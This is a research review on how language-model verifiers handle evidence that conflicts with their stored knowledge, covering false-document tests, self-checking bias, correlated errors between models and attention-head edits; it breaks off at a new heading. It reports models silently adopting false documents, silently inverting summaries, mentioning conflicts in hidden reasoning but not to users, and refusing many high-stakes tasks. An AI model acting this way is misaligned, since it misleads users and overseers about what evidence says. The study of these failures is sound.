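Researchers should ask for the quotation in a separate run, because asking for it changes the task. Copying the sentence puts it next to the verdict, which may fix the error the researcher is trying to explain. A correct quotation also doesn't prove that the model used the sentence the first time.

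A model's verdict before reading the evidence can rule out memory as the cause of its final verdict more easily than it can prove that memory was the cause. In a DRUID example about how fast carbon dioxide is building up in the atmosphere, Llama gave "true" a probability of 0.67 before reading the passage and 0.26 afterwards. According to the passage, the claim was accurate. Memory can't have overruled the evidence here, because the two agreed. When they disagree, researchers should analyse true and false claims separately, in case the model is biased towards one label.

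Moving or shortening text can also change answers for reasons unrelated to its content. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, inserted text after individual sentences in medical, general-knowledge and DRUID questions. On the medical questions, inserting only blank space changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer from wrong to right in 5.2% of insertions and from right to wrong in 12.5%. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the figure was 1.4% in each direction. Insertions that added no information mostly changed answers that had been close to a tie. A researcher who moves the Garman passage should therefore also move an irrelevant passage of the same length for comparison.

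Neither DRUID nor the long-prompt study applies all four controls to the same claims. Bernardelle and colleagues could add the comparison with prior verdicts without running any model again, because they already have the answer each model gave to every claim when it was shown no evidence. Comparing those answers with the errors each model made on buried passages would show how often it returned to its earlier verdict and how often it abandoned a correct one for no apparent reason.

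## Frontier models given persuasive false documents

In the PAVE tests, small and superseded verifiers often changed a correct verdict when given false evidence. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models had the same weakness, and whether their answers mentioned that a document contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two with publicly downloadable weights, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

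### Expert questions and invented documents

The researchers sampled 150 questions on health, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. A language model screened them for plausible wrong answers, which left 142. The researchers then kept only the 86 that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. If a model gets one of these wrong after reading a document, a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

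One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest. His blood pressure is very low, his neck veins are swollen and his heart sounds are inaudible, but his breath sounds are normal. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains the fluid pressing on the heart. The false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. The normal breath sounds are evidence against this, but the document claims that breath sounds can seem normal early on and are hard to judge during a noisy resuscitation.

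A language model wrote a passage supporting each wrong answer, without being told whether the answer was right. Each passage was then rewritten as a LinkedIn post from an invented expert, an encyclopedia-style article with citations, and a formal paper with at least eight references.

### Choosing between memory and the document

The multiple-choice test used only the encyclopedia-style articles. Each model received the article, the question and the options, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then chose a letter. For comparison, the researchers added questions and passages from Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA and from FaithEval.

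For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) took grade-school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented support for a false answer, such as that wood is magnetic. Their prompt tells the tested model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the false answer counts as correct. Models often fall back on common knowledge in this test, which *HalluLens* (2025) therefore treats as a weakness. Luo and colleagues left out that instruction and counted the false answer as a failure, so a model that does badly on the original test can do well on theirs.

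The five models chose the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval. They did so more often with the new expert articles than with the older passages, especially on psychology. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models. The samples were small. They started with 50 questions from ConflictQA, 25 from FaithEval and 25 per expert subject, and the researchers then removed those that at least one model couldn't answer reliably.

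Models may have done worst on psychology partly because its wrong answers are less clearly wrong. The screening step was meant to find wrong answers based on a real position in the field, and one of its labels for a conflict is "competing theoretical framework". Accepting an article that defends a rival theory is a smaller mistake than accepting the wrong emergency procedure.

The prompt also doesn't specify whether the model should answer from the document alone or also from its training. A model that picks thoracentesis may be treating the question as a reading test, and that answer would be correct if the task is to judge what the document supports. Whether the response mentions the disagreement is more informative than which answer it gives, because the user needs to know about the disagreement in either case.

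### Silent and flagged adoption

Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so much more often than the other four models. The models flagged the conflict least often for the psychology articles, which also misled them most.

Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. Silent adoption was more common. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen. It does less harm because the user has a reason to check. A model can also keep its own answer without mentioning that the document contradicts it, and the user may then assume that the document supports the answer.

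Every model kept its own answer more often when it had flagged the conflict. But an implausible document makes a model more likely both to flag the conflict and to keep its answer, so this pattern doesn't show that flagging helps a model resist false documents. Suppose a model reads 100 absurd documents and 100 convincing ones, and flags 60 of the absurd ones and 10 of the convincing ones. Whether or not it flags a document, it keeps its answer on 80% of the absurd ones and 20% of the convincing ones. It then keeps its answer in 50 of the 70 flagged cases (71%) and 50 of the 130 others (38%), even though flagging has no effect.

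A model's answer can also cause it to flag the conflict. If it has already settled on pericardiocentesis, it has to explain in its justification why it disagrees with the article. To find out whether flagging helps, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by asking the model to comment on conflicts in a random half of the runs.

Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justification for the user. Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict at all, but they classified the answers using only the justification. Some of these models had mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and left it out of the justification. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the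 reasoning would miss many of them.

### Refusing the task or correcting the document

In a more realistic test, the false document came with an ordinary request. The stab-wound case used the same document in two versions: the user wanted help expanding personal study notes in the low-stakes version and updating an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes one. An automated judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, recorded whether each response produced the requested text, flagged the conflict, corrected the false claim and made clear which statements came from the document.

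GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the others, but was less likely than GPT-5.4 to flag the conflict when it did the task. Refusing and correcting sometimes overlapped. Of 74 refusals that the researchers read, only 9 gave the user nothing, and some included a corrected draft. About 60% of the refusals cited concerns about clinical accuracy.

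The document's style mattered mainly for Claude, which refused more often as documents became more formal. All the models were less clear about which statements came from the document when it was more formal. Style may not be the whole cause, because the formal documents were also longer and more detailed. In the stab-wound case, the LinkedIn post has 120 words and the encyclopedia-style article has 581.

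Only Claude and GPT-5.4 did fewer of the tasks when the stakes were high, and the stakes made little difference to how often any model flagged the conflict. Luo and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to refuse more and flag more as the risk rises, and no model did so throughout. This standard is odd for flagging, because a model could pass by flagging 10% of false documents in study notes and 30% in hospital protocols, but would fail if it flagged every false document, since its rate couldn't rise with the risk.

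The plausibility of the false claim had a clearer effect. The five models rated the encyclopedia-style articles from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true). As the rating rose from 0 to 3, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. The share that did the task rose from about 80% to nearly all, and Claude accounted for almost all of that increase.

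This result partly follows from the setup, since a model is very unlikely to flag a false claim that it judges to be true. But the same models had answered these questions correctly without a document, so the high ratings suggest that some articles changed which claims the models judged to be true.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical multiple-choice questions and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The average over 11 model configurations was 51.5%, but the rate depended on the sentence's apparent source. It was 65.2% when the sentence had no source, 69.5% when it appeared to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline, and 18.5% when it was presented as a patient's own belief.

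At the higher of two reasoning settings, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4, 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these changes may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence in 84.3% of them.

### Asking the model to look for the conflict

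Warning the model that the added text might be false lowered the rate by 10 to 14 points in three models. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, went further and made the model work through the conflict before it answered. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved passages to answer from. The researchers use the term context compliance for cases where the passage determines the answer even though it contradicts what the model knows. Their prompt has five steps:

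1. Extract the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers and decide whether they conflict.
4. If they do, find the statements responsible and judge whether they contradict established history or science.
5. Settle the conflict and give the most reliable answer.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2,250 items from FEVER, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The same model had altered the passages in one of four ways. The table shows the share of correct answers.

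| Prompt | Names swapped | Contradiction added | Dates shifted | Distractors added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Permission to overrule | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

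The "permission to overrule" prompt tells the model to prefer well-established knowledge when the passage seems to contradict it. This instruction alone produced about two-thirds of the gain from the five-step prompt. The five steps helped further with swapped names and added contradictions, but made little additional difference with the other two kinds of alteration.

With the original passages, the five-step prompt lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%. It therefore gains 15.1 points on altered passages and loses 17.7 on genuine ones. If a share $s$ of the passages is false, the prompt pays off only when

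$$15.1\,s>17.7\,(1-s)$$

which means that more than 54% of the passages have to be false. Few searches return results that bad. A way to use the five steps only where they are needed would help, but the researchers' attempt barely worked. They had Gemini score how strongly each passage contradicted its answer and sent the top-scoring 30% of altered items through the five steps. This gave an accuracy of 68.5%, when a random 30% would be expected to give 67.5%.

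Strangely, the five-step prompt did better on altered passages than on genuine ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained enough information to find the answer, and that their automatic scoring may have accepted hedged answers. The first explanation fits the first row of the table, where Gemini got only 44.7% right with no passage, so even the altered passages helped it overall. Gemini didn't know the answers to many of these questions, so its score on them partly measures how well it reads.

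In a harsher test, the researchers gave Gemini 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and supplied the misconception as the passage (for example, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis). Accuracy was 15.0% with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the five steps. They didn't test Gemini on these questions without a passage, so it is unclear how often the misconception turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

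Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that step 2 asks for the model's own answer after it has already seen the passage. If a convincing article has persuaded the model that thoracentesis is right, the model may give that as its own answer and then find no conflict in step 3. The prompt can therefore fail when a false article is persuasive, which is when the user most needs it.

The researchers also tested whether the written steps determine the answer by inserting text into the reasoning which said that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. Accuracy hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although the five-step prompt had raised it by 2 to 5 points. The inserted text is effectively an instruction as well as a false statement, so Gemini may just have followed it. In the Claude models, the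 written conflict check may not determine the answer.

### What to report when the evidence looks wrong

A verifier that disbelieves a passage can mislead its user by leaving out its doubt or by letting the doubt change its account of the passage. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise documents, some of which contradicted the models' beliefs. The researchers accepted summaries that reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. They consider silent inversion the most dangerous failure, in which the summary states the opposite of the document with no notice to the reader.

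A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently inverted 6.2% of documents on topics such as health misinformation and social bias before a stage of training on preferred and rejected responses, and 46.9% after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 silently inverted only 1.3% of these documents but refused to summarise 46.6%. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, added a separate disclaimer to 24.4%.

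A verifier that made the same error would report that a passage naming Matt Garman as chief executive refutes the claim that he holds the job. In the support task, it should return "supported" and put its doubt in a separate field. It could explain there that the model remembers Andy Jassy, that the job may have changed hands since its training, and that a recent company page would settle the question. In the truth task, the verdict may contradict the passage, but the user still needs to know what is in the passage and why the verifier rejected it. The remembered answer should come from a separate request without the passage, for the reason Chen and colleagues give.

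How a model words its doubt also matters. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had 300 people rate false statements before and after reading a model's response. English speakers rated a statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after a response that disputed it only indirectly, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation. German speakers showed a similar pattern, but Chinese speakers did not. The responses in the wider set these examples came from averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. A separate field for the objection would at least make it easier to find.

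Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally flagged a conflict over a correct document. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passages are false, and a verifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the accurate ones. It will flag 18 false passages and 49 accurate ones. In that case, a flag is a good reason to search again but a poor reason to reverse the verdict.

A second search can help a capable model. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool and had it verify its sources on a set of very hard questions, the rate at which a false sentence overturned a correct answer fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With the same tool, the rate for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still 40.7%.

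## Models checking their own claims

Developers often have a language model check its own text, either to remove unsupported sentences before anyone reads them or to measure how factual the model is. The verifier has then learned the same false information as the writer.

Suppose a model whose training data ended in early 2024 writes that Adam Selipsky is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, although Matt Garman took over from him that June. The case against letting it check its own claim has four steps:

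1. The model wrote the claim because it believes it.
2. When the same model checks the claim, it still believes it.
3. Belief can override evidence, so the model may return "supported" even with a passage naming Matt Garman in the prompt.
4. The errors a model believes most firmly, which most need correcting from outside, are therefore the likeliest to pass.

### Slips and stable errors

A model chooses its words partly at random, so some of its false statements are slips rather than errors in its memory. For example, it might write once that Nikola Tesla caught cholera in 1874 and give the right year, 1873, the next nine times. The model could well detect that mistake, because its memory is right.

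In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated slips from errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

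Models were also worse at recognising these errors. When Llama 3.1 8B rated whether its own science answers were true, its ratings separated right answers from slips with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, but from self-consistent errors with a score of only 0.63. The score for a method that looks for disagreement among the samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. The model received no evidence in any of these tests, so the results bear on the first two steps of the argument but not the third.

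A model can also reject an answer that it usually gives. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro solve a competition maths problem 200 times. The wrong answer, 1, came up 124 times and the right one, 601, only once. But when Gemini judged each solution repeatedly, it gave the one ending in 601 a score of 0.98 and those ending in 1 a score of 0.36. A model can check a maths solution by working through its steps again, but checking the sentence about Adam Selipsky, which has no steps, takes the same piece of knowledge as writing it.

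### How many believed errors survive

In PAVE, verifiers given gold evidence corrected 24.7% to 43.7% of their confident errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false but confidently believed, and a search finds gold evidence for each false claim. At PAVE's rates, between 56 and 75 of the false claims would remain after the check. If the verifier also rejected 2% of the true claims, the share of false claims in the text would fall from 10% to between 6% and 8%.

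This assumes that PAVE's rates carry over to claims that the model wrote itself, which nobody has shown. Models might catch more false claims than those rates imply, because PAVE's evidence didn't always settle the claims. When Kortukov and colleagues gave models real documents, the models repeated a remembered wrong answer in at most 6.2% of cases. At that rate, about six false claims would remain instead of 56. But those models were answering open questions, whereas a verifier is shown the false answer. Models might also catch fewer false claims if they are more lenient towards their own writing. And PAVE counts two kinds of confident error, supporting a false claim and refuting a true one, while a model would presumably support the false claims in its own text.

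### The effect on a factuality score

Surviving errors also distort the score when a developer uses the verifier to measure how factual a model is. Let $p$ be the true share of correct claims, $f$ the rate at which the verifier rejects true claims, and $m$ the rate at which it passes false ones. The share of claims that the verifier passes is:

$$\text{measured}=p(1-f)+(1-p)m$$

With $p=0.90$, $f=0.02$ and $m=0.60$, this gives $0.882+0.060=0.942$. The model appears to be wrong on about 6% of its claims when it is actually wrong on 10%.

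The score also understates progress. If $f$ and $m$ stay the same, each percentage point of real improvement raises the score by only $1-f-m$, or 0.38 points, so a model that cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% gains less than two points. But $m$ may rise. If the model improves by making fewer slips, its remaining errors are mostly claims it believes, and it will pass a larger share of them.

Comparisons between models also become less reliable. Suppose a second model is also right 90% of the time, but the first model, again acting as verifier, passes only 40% of the second model's errors. The second model scores 0.922, two points below the first, although the two are equally accurate. A developer can estimate $f$ and $m$ by having people label a sample of the claims, and then solve the formula for $p$, but needs to do this separately for each pair of writer and verifier.

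### GPT-3.5 checks its answers against passages

Huo, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2023) ran an early test of self-checking with retrieved evidence in *Retrieving Supporting Evidence for Generative Question Answering*. GPT-3.5 answered 6,980 search-engine questions from memory. A program then searched a collection of over 8 million passages using the question and answer together, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the retrieved passage supported its answer. The researchers left out cases where GPT-3.5 said the answer or the passage did not address the question.

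They then checked 100 "yes" and 100 "no" verdicts by hand for each kind of evidence. They weighted the results by how often GPT-3.5 gave each verdict to estimate roughly how many answers the evidence supported and how many unsupported answers GPT-3.5 accepted.

| Evidence | Supported, according to GPT-3.5 | Supported, estimated from hand checks | Unsupported answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's summary of three passages | 92% | 79% | 64% |
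| Top passage from neural search | 94% | 78% | 76% |
| Top passage from keyword search | 96% | 74% | 85% |
| Passage chosen by annotators | 84% | 54% | 68% |

GPT-3.5 rejected at most about 2% of the supported answers, so an $m$ of 0.60 and an $f$ of 0.02 are plausible for a verifier of that generation. But an unsupported answer can still be true, and the annotators' passages often addressed a different aspect of the question than GPT-3.5's answer did.

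Most of the wrongly accepted answers made several assertions, and the passage supported only some of them, so GPT-3.5's belief in its answers was probably not the main cause of the errors. For example, GPT-3.5 had written that Van Gogh used thick impasto and strong colours and often painted outdoors, and it accepted a passage that mentioned only the impasto. In other cases, it attributed content from its own answer to the passage. It had defined an anchor in literature as a recurring symbol that represents a character's values or memories. The passage described a source of stability and support, but GPT-3.5 wrote that the passage mentioned the recurring symbol.

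In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 split each answer into single statements and checked them separately. With neural search, 17 of 100 "supported" verdicts were wrong, compared with 18 for whole answers, even though checking single statements should have fixed the problem of partial support. Huo and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, and only on its own answers, so their results can't show whether the model was biased towards its own answers or just a weak verifier.

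In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) report about 90% accuracy on FEVER when models verified their own outputs against retrieved documents. But the verification prompt also contained the correct answer from the dataset, which no deployed system would have.

### A model's own passage beside a retrieved one

Some systems have a model write a background passage about a question and then read it alongside a retrieved one. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested models on cases where the two passages disagree and only one contains the right answer. The passages were about equally long and appeared in random order. Each model had already given the answer found in each passage when it read that passage alone.

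GPT-4 answered 91.3% of Natural Questions items correctly when only the passage it had written was right, but just 17.7% when only the retrieved passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same pattern.

A further test points to a cause other than shared belief for GPT-3.5's preference for its own passages. The test used only cases where the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both its own passage and the retrieved one. In the Natural Questions cases where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 gave its own passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% of the time and its remembered answer 0.9% of the time. The preference was as strong as before, even though GPT-3.5 did not give its own passage's answer when asked directly.

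Two features of the text partly explain why models prefer passages they generated to retrieved ones. The generated passages were more similar to the question, and the preference was stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. They were also complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut its passages out of longer articles. When the researchers cut the generated passages off in the same way, Llama 2 13B's preference on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means the model always follows its own passage.

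The models also preferred passages by other language models, though usually less strongly than their own. A verifier that reads a fluent draft next to a fragment of a web page may therefore favor the draft, whether or not it would have made the same claim itself. This is a reason to give the verifier the claim without the rest of the draft.

### Do verifiers favour their own errors?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. To isolate it, researchers have to keep the claim and the evidence the same and change only the judge. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions, and each then judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of about 20,000 wrong answers.

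Some models accept more answers than others, and some write more convincing errors. After adjusting for both, the researchers found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A verifier that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, for example, would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

Part of this is that models generally prefer their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. Jin and colleagues conclude that models are especially lenient towards their own errors. But one model, Gemma 4, accounts for about 60% of that average, and two of the six models had a slightly stronger preference for their right answers, so the extra leniency towards errors is much less well established than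 the general preference.

The models also tended to repeat their mistakes. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model start again from the image, it made the same error or a compatible one about three-quarters of the time and found the right answer 8% of the time. When the verdict was given to the models as feedback over five rounds, they corrected at most 6% of their initially wrong answers on any dataset.

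These errors came mostly from misreading an image rather than remembering a false fact. The verifier also had no information that the writer lacked, whereas a fact-checker's passage may contain something new. One small experiment did give the verifier new information, the coordinate needed to judge whether a marked region lay left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Correct verdicts rose only from 48% to 57%, so these verifiers often failed to use decisive evidence even when no remembered fact was involved.

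Self-preference is easy to misdiagnose unless models check each other's work as well as their own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 look for errors in the steps of difficult maths solutions. Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the cause may be that Gemini's errors are harder to spot. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on facts the models remember, with retrieved passages to check against.

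Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more pairs, using 37 models and nine sets of problems but no retrieved evidence. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set of answers. In the factuality example, 88.2 of every 94.2 accepted claims are true, or 93.6%, so checking raises accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a verifier in the same family, and most from one in another family. Among pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Verification also helped less on tasks that depend on factual recall than on maths and logic, which is a concern for fact-checking.

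Reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for older model families. If so, the model has already missed the errors left in its final answer once, and is likely to miss them again in a second check.

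### Training a model to check itself

Self-checking can improve with training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen 2.5 models to judge their own maths solutions, rewarding them when a judgment matched the answer key. They then tested the models on solutions written by another model. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% for the smallest model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the largest. Training the same models to solve problems instead raised the smallest model's judging accuracy by less than half a percentage point and lowered the middle one's by 4.6 points.

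This shows that training can improve judging as a separate skill. But the training data left out every problem the model got wrong on all eight attempts, because such problems gave little useful signal. These problems are the closest equivalent in maths to a false belief that the model repeats every time. The method therefore teaches a model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones on problems it can sometimes solve, and the published results don't show whether it would help with a fact the model has learned wrong.

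### A verifier from another family

Another option is to have a different model check the claims. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

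GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a different model or because it was a good reviewer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better on its own than Claude, which suggests that using a different model isn't enough by itself. The errors were planted, so they did not come from anything false that Claude had learned. Song therefore shows that two models catch different errors, but not that one corrects false information the other has learned.

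Whether one model can catch another's errors depends partly on how often they hold the same false beliefs. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Their data covered 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.

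The two figures measure different things. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and with just three wrong options, they could easily pick the same one. The 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's stable errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, and the answers were open-ended. It is more useful for choosing a second verifier, but it comes from one pair of models, and the second was five times as large as the first.

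A second verifier would catch far fewer of the 100 confidently believed errors if it shared many of the same beliefs. At the rates from PAVE, a verifier that shares 10 of the beliefs would pass 6 to 8 of those errors, and one that shares 60 would pass 34 to 45. Both ranges exclude any other errors the verifier passes by mistake.

The overlap in models' errors may be growing. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for grading others inflated the scores of less accurate models, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. That is a concern for set-ups such as the encyclopedia test, in which one OpenAI model checked articles by another.

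Other measurements also suggest that different models make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong answer, though a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

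Using a stronger verifier may matter as much as using one from a different model family. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect self-consistent errors from a model's internal activity. For Qwen 2.5 7B's science answers, a classifier that used only that model's activity scored 0.825. Adding activity from Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.879, and adding it from Qwen 2.5 72B raised it to 0.869. With 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 0.845 for Llama and 0.836 for Qwen. Llama's advantage over Qwen was about 0.01 at each size, while the larger models' advantage over the smaller ones was about 0.03.

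When both models have learned the same falsehood, checking a claim with the second adds little. Suppose each model passes 60% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, 36% of false claims would get past both. If they always made the same mistakes, 60% would, because the second check would catch nothing the first had missed. Their agreement might even make a false claim look better established than it is.

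Two models from rival companies whose training data ended in early 2024 will probably both remember Adam Selipsky as chief executive of Amazon Web Services. A newer model from either company probably won't. For facts that change, a developer should therefore consider when a verifier's training data ended as well as who made it. Common misconceptions are harder to avoid, because models of any date may have learned them from the same kinds of text. In that case, a second verifier helps only if it gives the retrieved passage more weight than the first did.

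## Decoding and training methods that tie the verdict to the evidence

If a verifier gives passages too little weight, developers can edit its internal activity, adjust the probabilities of its answers or train it further instead of looking for another verifier. Rewording the prompt is easier, but a strict instruction did little to help GPT-4o when the false references were believable. All of these methods could reduce memory override just by making the verifier follow whatever it reads, so they need testing on false passages as well as accurate ones.

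### Attention heads that favour memory or the passage

In each layer of a language model, attention heads carry information between words and add their outputs to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next word. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a single head's output to see which answer scores highest.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. Among the 384 attention heads of Pythia 1.4B, they found one that made the remembered city more likely and another that made the prompt's city more likely. They multiplied the first head's contribution by −0.7, which weakened it and reversed its direction. Across about 63,000 prompts, the model then gave the prompt's city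 88% of the time and the remembered one 4%.

Pushing the model back towards its memory was harder. The memory head also mainly promoted geographic information, so there is little reason to expect the same edit to work on a claim about a chief executive.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) calls the two types memory heads and context heads, and finds them in the middle and late layers. This fits a later finding by Fouilhé and colleagues that, in every model family they tested, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the layers. The 2024 paper's method, PH3, switches off a group of either memory heads or context heads.

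A head's role can change with the prompt, however. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They looked at the four heads whose removal most helped the prompt's answer when the prompt had only a swapped name. When the prompt had a fluent false passage instead, removing two of those four helped the remembered answer. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the swapped name but lowered it by 0.17 with the false passage.

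Edits that work separately can also interfere with each other. With fluent passages, the probability of the answer Li and colleagues wanted was 0.03 before any edit, 0.12 with the best single edit, 0.24 with the best three, and only 0.14 with the best ten.

They explain the interference with a toy model that has two layers and one head in each. The toy model can recall a stored fact about a subject, and it can repeat the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The head in the upper layer does both jobs. When a prompt calls for both, the model recalls the fact if

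$$e^{C_1}C_3<e^{C_2}C_4$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine how much the head attends to the word it could repeat and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ determine how strongly it then writes the repeated word and the stored fact. The upper head depends on the lower one's output to repeat a word, so removing the lower head makes the upper one recall facts instead. If a researcher removes both heads because both had favoured the prompt, the edit also removes the memory it was meant to bring out.

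Their own method, JuICE, selects a few heads whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict. It runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. Against fluent false passages, this raised Gemma 2B's average accuracy across six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. JuICE can also be used in the other direction, and it raised the average on five tests where the model was supposed to follow the prompt from 45.0% to 66.2%.

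A developer can set JuICE to always favour the passage in the support task. The right setting for the truth task depends on whether the passage is true, which the fact-checker is still trying to find out.

Attention heads may also be only part of the mechanism. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied models that take images as well as text. When a passage contradicted what a model had learned about a building or person named in the prompt, attention to the passage suppressed the separate layers that normally retrieve facts. Blocking that attention brought the remembered answer back, mostly because those layers became active again.

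When the prompt showed a picture instead of a name, the model recognised the subject too late for this suppression to work. Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered country for a building 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. The gap was small in the 27-billion-parameter version. An edit tuned on text might therefore fail for some models when the verifier has to check a photograph.

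Hagström and colleagues included PH3, which suppresses memory heads, in their comparison of techniques. Like tuned prompts, it helped much more on CounterFact than on realistic passages. It also made models more likely to change their answers after reading an irrelevant passage. A verifier edited this way would override evidence less often but be more easily swayed by irrelevant passages.

### Counting the passage twice

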